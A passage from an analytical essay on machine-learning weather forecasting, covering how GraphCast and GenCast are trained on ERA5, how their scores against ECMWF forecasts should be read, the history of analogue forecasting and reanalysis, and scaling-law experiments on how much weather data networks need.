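If the mesh had only its shortest edges, information could travel along at most 16 of them, or roughly 1,900 km, in a six-hour step. GraphCast therefore keeps the edges of all the coarser meshes too, and the longest of these span about 7,000 km. Lam and colleagues trained a version without the long edges to test how much they matter. It did worse on nearly everything and no longer beat HRES at predicting the height of pressure surfaces less than five days ahead. Disturbances in pressure can cross thousands of kilometres in six hours, which may be why the long edges help most with these forecasts.

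### One training step

Suppose the training program picks 06:00 UTC on 1 March 1995 as a starting time. It loads the ERA5 states for midnight, 06:00 and noon, and gives the network the first two as input. It also gives the network a few facts that need no forecasting, such as the amount of sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, the time of day and year, and the position of land and sea. In total, the input has 474 numbers for each grid point. The program withholds the noon state for now.

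The network predicts how much each value will change between 06:00 and noon, and the program adds these changes to the 06:00 state to get a forecast for noon. Predicting the change is easier than predicting the whole state, since most of the atmosphere looks much the same six hours later.

Only then does the program use the noon state from ERA5. It subtracts the recorded value from the forecast at every point and computes

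$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{227} a_i\,w_j\,s_j\,(\hat{x}_{ij}-x_{ij})^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the forecast for variable $j$ at grid point $i$, $x_{ij}$ is the ERA5 value, and $N$ is the number of grid points, a little over a million. The factor $a_i$ corrects for the area of the grid box. The factor $s_j$ divides by the variance of the variable's usual six-hour changes, so that errors in kelvins, metres per second and grams of water become comparable. An error of 1 °C counts as ¼ if the temperature usually changes by about 2 °C in six hours, and as 4 if it usually changes by 0.5 °C.

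The last factor, $w_j$, reflects how much the developers care about each variable. Lam and colleagues gave temperature two metres above the ground ten times the weight of wind near the ground or pressure at sea level. For the upper air they made the weight proportional to pressure, so everything from the 50-hectopascal level (about 20 km up) upward gets only 0.66% of the total weight.

The program does this for 32 starting times at once, one on each chip, uses the combined errors to adjust the network's parameters, and then picks 32 new starting times. The main part of the training made 300,000 such adjustments, using 9.6 million forecasts. It therefore started from each of the 56,980 states in the training years about 170 times on average.

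In this procedure the archive provides both the input and the answer, so the check is a trivial subtraction. Each adjustment took about eight seconds on average. If each one had required a six-hour wait for the real weather, 300,000 adjustments in a row would have taken about 205 years. Because states could be reused, GraphCast never ran short of checks, even though it ran out of new weather after about the first half a percent of its training. From then on, it trained mostly on dates it had already used.

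A network trained only on ERA5 inputs does less well when it starts from its own slightly wrong output. So Lam and colleagues finished the training with 11,000 adjustments on longer forecasts, of up to twelve steps. In the example, the network now takes its own forecast for noon and the ERA5 state for 06:00 as inputs, and predicts 18:00. The adjustments take account of every step in the forecast, so a mistake on the third day can change how the network calculates the first six hours.

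The developers also used the archive to choose between designs, training candidates on data from 1979–2015 and scoring them on 2016 and 2017. They found, for example, that two input states worked better than one, and that a third didn't help enough to justify the extra memory. Once the design was final, they retrained the network on data through 2017.

### GenCast and its noise

GenCast, Google DeepMind's successor to GraphCast, produces an ensemble of forecasts instead of one. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*. GenCast is a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise and is also used in many image generators.

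For a training example, the program takes two ERA5 states 12 hours apart and calculates the change over the following 12 hours. It adds random noise to that change and gives the network the noisy version, the two earlier states and the strength of the noise. If the temperature at some point rose by 3 °C and the noise is −5 °C, the network receives −2 °C for that point and has to estimate the true rise of 3 °C from the earlier weather and the surrounding points. The program scores the estimate by its squared error, with nearly the same weights as for GraphCast. The network can mostly recover the details from the noisy field when the noise is light, but has to rely on what usually follows such weather when the noise is heavy.

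GenCast starts each 12-hour step with noise in place of the unknown change in the weather. It removes the noise in 20 stages, which take 39 runs of the network, to produce one realistic change that it adds to the latest state. A 15-day forecast takes 30 of these steps, or 1,170 runs. Starting again with different noise gives a different forecast from the same initial weather. Price and colleagues made 50 such forecasts for each date, to match the 50 members of ENS.

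GenCast uses GraphCast's encoder and decoder, with a transformer between them that works on the mesh. It trained for two million steps on a coarse version of ERA5, with points 1° apart, and then for another 64,000 steps on the full 0.25° version. Unlike GraphCast, it never trained on its own output.

The 12-hour step shows how closely such a model follows the way ECMWF made its training data. ERA5 states a given number of hours apart are more alike when they come from the same 12-hour assimilation window than when they come from neighbouring windows. A network with a six-hour step has to learn changes both within and between windows, although the difference comes from the assimilation system and not from the weather. With a 12-hour step, every change crosses into the next window.

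### The scores against physics-based forecasts

Bi and colleagues reported that Pangu-Weather had a lower RMSE than the operational IFS on every variable they tested, typically by about 10%. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface five days ahead, the errors were roughly 30 metres for Pangu-Weather and 34 metres for the IFS. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were usually as accurate as IFS forecasts with lead times 10 to 15 hours shorter. For 88 named tropical cyclones in 2018, its three-day forecasts misplaced the storm's eye by an average of 120 km, compared with 162 km for HRES.

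The comparison favoured Pangu-Weather in two respects. First, Bi and colleagues scored both systems against ERA5, so the IFS had an error at hour zero. Second, Pangu-Weather's forecasts started at midnight and noon. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, the journal version of the GraphCast paper, that ERA5 uses nine hours of later observations at those times, while HRES uses three. The six extra hours aren't obviously negligible next to an advantage of 10 to 15 hours, though they don't translate directly into six hours of lead time. Bi and colleagues called the cyclone comparison "somewhat unfair" because the two systems started from different data.

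Lam and colleagues were more careful, starting GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 also has only three hours of later observations, and scoring each system against its own starting states. HRES forecasts from those hours stop before day four, so for longer lead times they used HRES forecasts from midnight and noon, which probably gave HRES a slight advantage. Not all later comparisons have followed this protocol. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, which introduced NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, scored Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and ECMWF's forecasts each against its own analysis, but used forecasts started at midnight and noon in 2020.

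GraphCast's best-known result is that it did significantly better than HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets. A target is one variable at one height and one lead time, with its score averaged over the globe and the test year. Lam and colleagues used five variables at 13 heights and four at or near the surface, 69 quantities in all, and scored each at 12-hour steps up to ten days ahead. For example, the temperature at 850 hectopascals counts as one target at three days ahead and another at three and a half.

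These targets overlap a great deal. A model that predicts a pressure pattern well on day three will usually also predict it well half a day later, and the winds depend on the pressure. The 1,380 targets therefore amount to far fewer than 1,380 independent tests. Price and colleagues acknowledge the same about their own list.

The percentage also depends on which targets are counted. HRES did best in the stratosphere, where GraphCast's training gave errors very little weight, although Lam and colleagues aren't sure that this is the reason. Leaving out the 50-hectopascal level removes 100 targets and raises GraphCast's share from 90% to 97%. Leaving out the 100-hectopascal level as well raises it to 99.7%. Which figure is most useful depends on whether someone cares about conditions 20 km up or about rain and wind at the ground.

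GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS than ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. (The preprint, *GenCast*, by Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023), gave 97.4%.) This percentage is higher than GraphCast's, but it doesn't show that GenCast beat its rival more convincingly. The public archive of ENS forecasts has all 50 members only for the surface and eight levels in the lower atmosphere, so GenCast's targets left out the region where GraphCast had lost. The rivals, the scores and the test years also differed.

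Above all, the share of targets on which a model wins does not measure how much better its forecasts are. A model that was 1% better on 90 of 100 targets and 30% worse on the other ten would win on 90% of them but be a worse choice for most users. GraphCast's RMSE for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface was 7–14% lower than that of HRES, depending on lead time. For temperature near the ground 12 hours ahead, HRES was slightly better. GenCast's largest gains in CRPS were between 10% and 30%, mostly in the first three to five days. When Price and colleagues scored the average of each ensemble by RMSE instead, GenCast was at least as good as ENS on 96% of targets but significantly better on only 78%.

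Like Lam's team, Price and colleagues scored each model against its own record, using ERA5 for GenCast and the starting states of ECMWF's operational HRES forecasts for ENS. The same tracking program found 23% more tropical cyclones in the HRES states than in ERA5, so they repeated one of their cyclone tests with both models scored against the HRES states. This put GenCast at a disadvantage, but it still did better than ENS beyond the first day.

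All these figures describe models from 2022–2024 and physics-based forecasts from 2018 and 2019, when ENS ran on a coarser grid than it does today. GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on 250 of the 252 targets for which the two teams' results could be compared, with both models given the same starting states and scored against the same record. Google DeepMind's FGN, also known as WeatherNext 2, has since outperformed GenCast, the baseline in the FGN paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). *ArchesWeatherGen*, published in April 2026, presents a model from another group that also beats ENS and aims to do so with modest computing.

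### What could have produced the skill

A large network could in principle memorise its training data, so a good score on a training year such as 1995 would prove little about GraphCast. The scores on 2018 and 2019 are much better evidence, because the networks never trained on those years. Lam and colleagues didn't look at any data from after 2017, or use it in their software, until they had settled the design. Bi and colleagues were a little less strict, because they monitored their networks on 2019 and tested them on 2018, which gave them access to data that a forecaster in 2018 couldn't have had. This probably made little difference, since training took too much computing for them to try many settings.

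One year is also a smaller sample than it seems. GraphCast's test had about 730 forecasts, two a day, but consecutive forecasts cover much of the same weather and tend to have similar errors. After correcting for this, Lam and colleagues estimated the effective number of forecasts at between 16 and 501, depending on the variable and lead time. GraphCast's advantage over HRES was still large enough to be clear for most targets.

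So the hindcasts are good evidence that the networks learned something that carries over to new years, but weaker evidence about what they learned. A network that scores well against ERA5 has learned to predict ERA5, including any biases of its assimilation system that persist from year to year. Tests outside ERA5 are needed to measure how much of the skill remains when forecasts start from other data and are scored against other records of the weather.

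Comparisons between networks show that design was part of the reason they learned so well, which can't be seen from the headline scores alone. FourCastNet also learned from ERA5, and Bi and colleagues compared it with Pangu-Weather on the same year. Its error for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface at five days was 56% larger than Pangu-Weather's and 39% larger than that of the IFS. FourCastNet was therefore well behind physics-based forecasting while Pangu-Weather was ahead of it, although both networks had the same archive and the same means of checking available.

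In a more controlled comparison, Price and colleagues removed the noise from GenCast's design, trained what remained to predict a single next state, and produced an ensemble by slightly altering the starting weather. This simpler model, GenCast-Perturbed, equalled or beat ENS on 82% of targets, so diffusion wasn't necessary for much of GenCast's success. But the full GenCast beat the simpler model on 99% of targets, and the simpler model's ensembles understated the uncertainty in its forecasts.

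Neither the verification account nor the data account explains much about model design, though both are compatible with it. A supporter of the verification account could argue that developers found the better designs by scoring candidates on past years, as they did with GraphCast's two input states. A supporter of the data account could reply that a better design only extracts more from a record that must already exist. The developers' own explanations don't settle the question either. Lam and colleagues credit test collections such as WeatherBench with helping the field advance, but also write that these methods depend "critically on large quantities of high-quality data".

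## What the order of events since the 1950s shows

Forecasters had both scores and archives long before 2022. Yet forecasts did not improve quickly during the decades in which forecasting centres scored them routinely, and success did not come soon after the first long archives. This suggests that neither easy checking nor a large archive was enough for fast progress, although the delays are weaker evidence against the two accounts than they first seem.

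### Decades of scored forecasts

The first computer forecasts ran on the ENIAC, an early American computer, around 1950. Routine scoring goes back at least to 1970, when the US Navy began four years of checks on its long-range forecasts, according to McConathy and Thormeyer (1974), in *Automated Long Range (Analog) Forecast Model*. ECMWF's long-running measure of progress is the anomaly correlation. An anomaly is the difference between a value and the average for that place and time of year. With $f_i$ the forecast, $v_i$ the analysis, $c_i$ the usual value and $w_i$ the area weight at point $i$, the score is

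$$\text{ACC}=\frac{\sum_i w_i(f_i-c_i)(v_i-c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(f_i-c_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(v_i-c_i)^2}}$$

If a forecast puts the height of the 500-hectopascal surface at +60, −30 and 0 metres relative to normal at three points, and the true values are +40, −40 and +20 metres, the score with equal weights is 0.89. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that predicts normal weather everywhere gets no credit. One of ECMWF's headline figures is the lead time at which this score drops to 0.8 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

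Physics-based forecasts gained about one day of lead time per decade at the same level of skill. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), which reproduces ECMWF's chart, says a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a typical three-day forecast in 1980. O'Reilly and colleagues give the same rate for seven-day forecasts over two recent decades and attribute the gain to better models and observations.

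The gains weren't steady. In *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues (2013) tried to explain why the northern score had stayed flat for more than three years from the end of 2009, even though ECMWF had introduced several new versions of its system that had each done better in tests before release. The score of hindcasts made with a fixed 2006–07 version rose by about 1.5% per decade from 2001, most likely because observations improved. By contrast, ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that 2025 brought the largest improvement in over a decade, after upgrades to the physics-based system.

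Forecasters also had an early estimate of how much forecasts could still improve. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), Edward Lorenz compared ECMWF's forecasts for each of 100 days with the analysis and with forecasts for the same day at other lead times. Two successive forecasts for the same day differ slightly, and how fast such differences grow indicates how well a nearly perfect model could do. Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. At a gain of one day of lead time per decade, that improvement would take thirty years.

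ECMWF gained only a day of lead time per decade, but each day may have required a large improvement in its system because forecast errors multiply as the forecast runs. If small errors doubled every two days, gaining four days would require starting errors a quarter as large.

Daniel Worrall, a researcher at Google DeepMind, annotated an ECMWF chart in his talk *Data over Dogma* (2026) to contrast the old rate with "1 day / 1 year" since machine learning arrived. The newer rate covers only a few years, including the one-off jump from replacing one kind of model with another, so it's too early to treat it as a lasting rate.

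These decades show that good ways of scoring forecasts don't produce fast progress on their own. But this history is a weak test of verifier's law, because until recently the people improving forecasts mostly wrote equations and code instead of training an AI. They could see from a score that a forecast was wrong, but not which equation or line of code to change.

Each attempt also took a lot of computing time. Worrall puts one forecast with the IFS at six to seven hours of computing and one with a machine-learning model at about a minute. Daily forecasts for a single test year, run one after another, would take the IFS about 99 days and the machine-learning model about six hours. ECMWF can run forecasts in parallel and test on coarser grids, but the difference remains large. A supporter of the verification account can fairly say that fast trial and error only became possible with neural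 networks. But neural networks sped it up by reducing the computing needed to produce a forecast, since comparing one with the recorded weather already took little.

### Forecasting from similar days

Long before neural networks, meteorologists tried to forecast directly from archives. They looked for a past day, called an analogue, whose weather resembled today's, and predicted the weather that had followed it. If today looks like 3 February 1958, the forecast for tomorrow is the weather of 4 February 1958.

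Lorenz tested the idea in 1969, chiefly to find out how quickly similar weather patterns drift apart. According to *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, a thesis that Lorenz supervised, he took data for 1963–1967 at three pressure levels and compared states from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other, which gave more than 400,000 pairs. Even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair. Lorenz expected the method to fail in practice because "no truly good analogues will be found within the recorded history of the atmosphere", as quoted in *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* (2018).

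The US Navy used analogues anyway, because its physics-based models had no skill beyond a few days. McConathy and Thormeyer describe an archive of northern-hemisphere charts going back to 1946. The Navy had reprocessed the older charts to resemble its current analyses, which makes the archive a distant forerunner of reanalysis. For each forecast, a computer searched about 1,680 past days from the same season.

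From March 1969 the Navy used the single best match, but its correlation with the current chart averaged only 0.70 to 0.75. The forecasts only occasionally beat persistence, which predicts that today's weather will continue, and climatology, which predicts the average for the time of year. From July 1970 the Navy averaged the ten best matches instead, which raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.20. The new forecasts beat persistence beyond two days and climatology out to six or seven days, which increased to eight days or more from 1973. But the changes they predicted were only about half as large as those that occurred. So a large archive, a fast computer and regular scoring produced useful forecasts in 1970, but only of broad patterns.

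A result from the mathematics of dynamical systems, Kac's lemma, explains why good matches are so rare. It says that the average wait before a system returns to a given set of states is proportional to one over the probability of finding it there. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, apply it to a system with $D$ dimensions, which is roughly the number of quantities that can vary independently. If a match must be within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range in every dimension, the average wait $\tau$ follows

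$$\tau\propto\frac{1}{P}\propto\varepsilon^{-D}$$

With ten dimensions and a tolerance of 5%, $\varepsilon^{-D}$ is $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion. If the constant of proportionality is one, that is the number of states needed, and a record with four states a day would have to span seven billion years. With three dimensions, 8,000 states would be enough, and the record would have to span five and a half years.

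The atmosphere has far more than ten dimensions. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that a record would have to cover about $10^{30}$ years to contain two states of the northern hemisphere that matched to within observational error (cited in Popovich, 2026, *Contraction versus Recurrence*). UCAR (2017), an American consortium for atmospheric research, reports that Lorenz thought 140 years of upper-air data would be enough to find good analogues. The two men probably had different standards for a good match, since the required length rises steeply with precision.

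*The prediction of future from the past* (2012) points out that close matches are scarce because of the number of dimensions, not because of chaos. Chaos limits how long a close match remains useful.

Hosni and Vulpiani concluded from the failure of analogues that bigger data doesn't generally lead to better predictions. Weather was their main example in a reply to a 2008 claim in *Wired* that abundant data had made the scientific method obsolete. Pangu-Weather appeared five and a half years after their paper. Yet *Prediction and Inference* (2024) still asked whether big data could succeed where Lorenz had failed, and answered by explaining why Lorenz had no chance of finding an analogue.

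The mathematics is right, but it applies to a forecaster who needs a past state that resembles the whole present one. Van den Dool had already relaxed that requirement in 1989. He reasoned that a 12-hour forecast for one place depends only on the weather around it, so he looked for matches within a radius of about 900 km. In 3,000 winter forecasts for a point over West Virginia, fifteen years of data almost always contained a match good enough to beat persistence. For a map of the eastern United States, he used different past days at each of 25 points, and the result still looked like real weather. He then found matches for the 12-hour forecast and used them to forecast the next 12 hours.

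GraphCast and Pangu-Weather also build long forecasts by repeating a short step, and they mainly need to learn how weather changes in response to its surroundings. If the atmosphere were divided into 30 regions, each with 100 possible kinds of local weather, there would be $100^{30}$, or $10^{60}$, possible global states, and an archive would never contain more than a tiny fraction of them. But a forecaster would only need to learn how each of the 100 kinds of local weather develops, or 3,000 cases if every region behaved differently. Real regions influence one another, so the actual reduction is smaller. GraphCast takes advantage of it by applying the same learned functions at every point of its mesh, so data from a storm over the Pacific can improve its forecasts for the Atlantic.

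A network doesn't need a close match even for a small region, because it fits a rule that covers the cases in between. If it is trained on examples of winds of 10 and 20 metres per second carrying warm air eastward, it can estimate the effect of a wind of 15. Popovich compares waiting for a match with fitting a model on Lorenz's set of three equations. Finding a match within 20% of the variable's typical spread took 222 steps on average, and finding one within 5% took 1,636, while the fitted model stabilised after a few dozen. This is a single-author preprint about a far simpler system than the atmosphere, and it measures accuracy differently for the two methods. Still, it illustrates why an archive that is far too short for finding matches can be long enough for fitting a model.

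The old failure therefore came as much from the method as from the data. Part of Hosni and Vulpiani's position still holds. They recommended a compromise between modelling and data, and a network trained on ERA5 is arguably such a compromise, because so much of the archive came from the IFS.

### Four generations of reanalysis

Long, consistent archives are younger than routine scoring but still much older than Pangu-Weather. ECMWF produced four main generations before the networks succeeded:

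| Reanalysis | Available | Period first covered | Approximate grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA-15 | Mid-1990s | 1979–1993 | 125 km |
| ERA-40 | 2003 | 1957–2002 | 125 km |
| ERA-Interim | Late 2000s, in stages | 1989 onwards, later extended back to 1979 | 80 km |
| ERA5 | 2017 for recent years, January 2019 for 1979 onwards | 1979 onwards, later extended back to 1940 | 31 km |

ERA-40 already covered 45 years, six more than GraphCast later used for training, so the length of the record would not have stopped someone with a suitable network from starting in 2003. A supporter of the data account would reply that quality also matters, since ERA-40 used an older, simpler assimilation method than 4D-Var and had very little satellite data for the years before 1979.

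That reply is harder to make for ERA-Interim, which used 4D-Var and covered more than thirty years by the early 2010s. Its successor, ERA5, was clearly better, since forecasts started from it are more skilful, but it was the same kind of record. Researchers had something close to ERA5 for most of a decade before a network trained on reanalysis rivalled ECMWF's forecasts.

### Neural networks before Pangu-Weather

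Few researchers tried to forecast global weather with modern neural networks during that decade. Two early attempts were by Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer at ECMWF in 2018 and by Jonathan Weyn and colleagues in 2019. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues say both used simple convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across a map, to predict a few variables from those variables alone. Weyn's team used a more complex network and more variables in 2020, as did Stephan Rasp and Nils Thuerey in 2021. The forecasts improved but remained considerably less accurate than physics-based ones.

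Rasp and colleagues released WeatherBench in 2020. Its most widely used version reduced ERA5 to points 5.6° apart, 2,048 for the whole globe, so that researchers could train a network without a supercomputer. The main test was predicting the height of the 500-hectopascal surface and the temperature at 850 hectopascals, three and five days ahead, for 2017 and 2018. The benchmark also gave scores for ECMWF's forecasts, so every team could see how far its own forecasts lagged behind them.

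Worrall calls this arrangement a "common task framework", meaning a shared dataset, a set of competitors and an automated scoring system. His examples include ImageNet and the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. He also mentions the Longitude Act of 1714, in which the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within 30 nautical miles. The Act set a test but supplied no dataset, and John Harrison's H4 chronometer didn't pass its sea trials until the 1760s. Success came much sooner after WeatherBench, in two years, but that gap is short enough that the timing could be partly coincidence. The teams behind the best models had their own reasons to enter the field and the means to build their own tests.

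In 2021 Martin Schultz and colleagues published a paper asking whether deep learning could beat numerical weather prediction. They thought it was "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but they expected that several fundamental breakthroughs would have to come first. This was a reasonable view given the scores at the time.

The gap closed within two years. In February 2022 Ryan Keisler presented a graph neural network, the type GraphCast also uses. According to Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, he claimed that it predicted humidity more accurately than the IFS after day three. FourCastNet appeared the same month, and its developers claimed that it matched the IFS on temperature near the ground. Pangu-Weather followed in November and GraphCast in December. According to *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025),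 work on ECMWF's own AIFS began in 2023, following GraphCast's approach, and the system became operational in February 2025.

Schultz and colleagues had asked whether deep learning could replace both data assimilation and the forecast model. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast addressed only the forecast model, and still needed an analysis to start from. But forecasting progressed sooner than Schultz and colleagues had suggested, mostly through larger and better-adapted versions of known kinds of network. Pangu-Weather, for example, adapted the vision transformer, which other researchers had introduced for images in 2020.

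### Several changes at once

Forecasts were scored for decades before machine-learning models succeeded, which suggests that easy checking was not sufficient for progress. The years between ERA-40 and Pangu-Weather suggest the same about abundant past data. But neither delay shows that scores or an archive were unnecessary, and all the leading models of 2022 had both.

We can't tell from the dates which ingredient was missing either, because data, shared evaluation, methods and computing all advanced within a few years, shortly before the breakthrough. ERA5 data going back to 1979 became available in January 2019. WeatherBench and the vision transformer both followed in 2020, and the generation of Google chips used to train GraphCast came into wide use around 2021. Worrall lists all four factors as the context for the change, without ranking them.

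The grids used in training make it less likely that ERA5's finer resolution was what made neural networks competitive. Keisler trained on data with points 1° apart, or about 110 km at the equator, and GenCast was trained mostly at the same spacing. ERA-Interim's 80 km grid was already finer than that. ERA5's greater accuracy may still have mattered, since a more accurate analysis remains more accurate when it is reduced to a coarser grid.

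The progress of the early networks is also hard to explain by data or checking alone. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers had the full ERA5 record from 1979 and could score hindcasts at once, yet the best networks went from far behind the IFS to roughly level with it. During those three years, the changes were mostly in the networks' size and design and the computing power used to train them. Training GraphCast's design on ERA-Interim would help to show how much of the delay before 2019 came from the data. If that network also rivalled HRES, ERA5's improvements over ERA-Interim would have had little to do with when the breakthrough came.

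## Experiments that change how much weather history a model sees

Experiments can separate causes that the dates can't, because researchers can vary a network's training data while scoring its forecasts the same way. Two groups have measured how forecast error falls as networks grow and train for longer on ERA5. Others have added recent years to the training data or removed the strongest storms from it.

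### More computing on the same archive

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error from its size, the amount of data it processes and the computing power used to train it. Developers of language models use these formulas to decide how large a network to build. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) looked for a scaling law in weather forecasting.

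Subramanian's team chose a plain design so that clever features wouldn't obscure the effects of model size and data. They used a Swin Transformer, the image network whose shifting windows Pangu-Weather also uses, with few changes for weather. Every version learned to predict 71 variables six hours ahead from about 333,000 hourly ERA5 states covering 1979–2016. The error score, called the loss, was the average squared error after scaling all variables to a comparable range. The team measured it on data from 2017 and kept 2020 for the final test.

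With a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, a developer can train a large network briefly or a small one for longer. A network that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough examples, and one that is too small can't make full use of the examples it gets. To find the best compromise, Subramanian and colleagues trained 15 networks, with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, and compared them at ten budgets from $6\times10^{16}$ to $6\times10^{19}$ operations. They trained each network only once. Over the last 5% of steps before each budget ran out, they shrank the adjustments to the network's parameters to zero, then recorded the loss. They then restored the network to its state before those steps and continued training towards the next budget.

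The best choices followed power laws. If $C$ is the budget, $N^\star$ the best number of parameters, $S^\star$ the best number of training examples (counting repeats) and $L$ the resulting loss, then

$$N^\star\propto C^{0.584},\qquad S^\star\propto C^{0.431},\qquad L\propto C^{-0.217}$$

Ten times the computing therefore calls for a network about 3.8 times as large and for 2.7 times as many examples. Over the thousandfold range of budgets, the third formula implies that the loss falls by 78%. The loss is a squared error, so the typical error falls by about 53%.

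At the largest of these budgets, the network closest to the best size had 204 million parameters. It trained in about six hours on 32 Nvidia chips and beat HRES on forecasts for 2020. After some training on longer forecasts, it roughly matched GraphCast on most variables, though not on temperature near the ground. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that GraphCast's training took around $10^{21}$ operations, about twelve times as many as this network's. By their operation counts, the 204-million-parameter network went through the training years only a little more than twice.

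All of this improvement came with the same 38 years of weather and the same scoring method. More computing could therefore also have produced a large part of the gain neural networks made between 2019 and 2022. Lam and colleagues say they chose GraphCast's size to fit their hardware's memory and describe it as the largest version they could practically train, so memory limited them before the length of ERA5 did.

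However, extra computing helps only while the network can still learn more from the archive. Subramanian and colleagues didn't repeat the exercise with, say, ten years of ERA5, so we can't tell from their results how much past weather data the early networks needed.

### Fourteen passes through ERA5

Subramanian and colleagues then used their formulas to plan two larger runs, using 5 and 37.5 times as much compute as any earlier run. The formulas gave sizes of 379 million and 1.23 billion parameters, and the team trained networks of 385 million and 1.24 billion. The larger run took 3.3 days on 64 chips, more chip time than all the smaller networks together.

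Both networks did worse than predicted. The size of the shortfall is easiest to see from an earlier run, in which a network of 115 million parameters reached a loss of 0.0068 with about $3\times10^{19}$ operations. The 1.24-billion-parameter network had 75 times that budget, so its loss should have been roughly

$$0.0068\times 75^{-0.217}\approx 0.0027$$

It levelled off at around 0.005. The typical error was therefore more than a third larger than the formula implies.

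Subramanian and colleagues blame the finite archive, mainly because the two large networks' loss on the training years kept falling, almost to the predicted value, while their loss on 2017 stopped improving. For the smaller networks, the two losses had fallen together. This divergence in the large networks is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that don't help with new cases. By the end, the 385-million-parameter network had gone through the training years about 6 times and the 1.24-billion-parameter network about 14 times.

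Subramanian and colleagues trained the largest network again with two forms of regularization, a standard remedy for overfitting. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, here a tenth, and weight decay keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. Both make it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. The gap between the two losses shrank, but the loss on 2017 levelled off near 0.006, slightly worse than before. Regularization reduced memorising without improving the forecasts. This is what one would expect if the network lacked new examples, which no change to the training method can supply.

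This is decent evidence, though it rests on two large runs and one attempted fix. The researchers stopped the regularized run after about 120,000 steps, compared with 288,000 for the original, and tuning the settings at this size would have taken too much compute. They consider limited data the most likely explanation but acknowledge that better settings might have helped.

There is also no fixed number of passes after which training on ERA5 stops helping. Fourteen passes over hourly states come to about 4.6 million comparisons with the archive. GraphCast made about twice as many, but it is a far smaller network with less capacity to memorise. Willard, Harrington and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Exploring Training Recipes for Large-Scale Transformer-Based Weather Prediction*, trained another lightly modified Swin network for 70 passes over six-hourly states, or about 3.9 million comparisons,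 and it beat the IFS. Pangu-Weather is harder to explain, since Bi and colleagues still expected longer training to help after 100 passes over hourly data. The point at which repetition stops helping must depend on the size of the network and the training method as well as on the archive. Still, Pangu-Weather was no more accurate than GraphCast after all those passes, while the 204-million-parameter network matched GraphCast's accuracy after about two passes.

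I would add one more doubt about the explanation.

The loss on new weather also levels off when a network has learned nearly everything that can be predicted from its input. An ERA5 state contains errors and omits anything smaller than its grid cells, so nobody could predict the next state from it perfectly. If the large networks were close to that limit, more years of data of the same quality would improve them little, but a more accurate record might improve them a lot. Subramanian and colleagues mention both the resolution and the quantity of the data as possible limits.

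Stephan Rasp of Google Research came to a similar view from the WeatherBench 2 rankings, writing in a set of slides that most machine-learning models perform about equally well and that ERA5 "seems to be the main limiting factor". Similar scores are weak evidence for this, because the models also share much of their design and forecast the same unpredictable atmosphere. Rasp also doesn't separate the length of ERA5 from its accuracy, though he attributes more than half of the potential improvement in large-scale forecasts to better starting states, which are a matter of accuracy.

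The six-hour loss also overstates how much longer forecasts improve. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) scored the same family of networks on forecasts of up to ten days for 2018–2022. More computing reduced the error at every lead time, but the proportional reduction shrank as the lead time grew. The relation between error and the amount of training data was also less consistent for some variables. For north–south wind near the ground, it largely broke down beyond about seven and a half days. Even if a longer archive brought the large networks back to the predicted loss, ten-day forecasts would probably improve much less than six-hour ones.

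### What "ten times the data" means

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, seem at first to have measured the value of data directly. They trained versions of five published models on ERA5 for 1979–2020 and scored them all on 2021 with the same squared error. Besides GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS, these were Microsoft's Aurora and SFNO, a network that represents the weather as waves on a sphere. The experiments took more than 430,000 hours of chip time. For each model, the loss $L$ fell with the amount of data $D$ roughly as

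$$L(D)=\alpha D^{-\beta}$$

An exponent $\beta$ of 0.5 means that ten times the data divides the squared error by $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2. The typical error is the square root of that, so it falls by a factor of about 1.8, or 44%. For the five exponents that Yu and colleagues report, the same sum gives:

| Model | Exponent | Squared error divided by | Fall in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 3.2 | 44% |
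| AIFS | 0.46 | 2.9 | 41% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 2.7 | 39% |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 2.3 | 34% |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 2.2 | 32% |

These results are weaker evidence for the data account than they look, because $D$ measures how much data the network processes during training, including repeats, rather than the size of the archive. Training a network for ten passes over one year of ERA5 gives the same $D$ as training it for one pass over ten years. The formula therefore predicts the same loss for both, even though the first run uses only a tenth as much distinct weather data.

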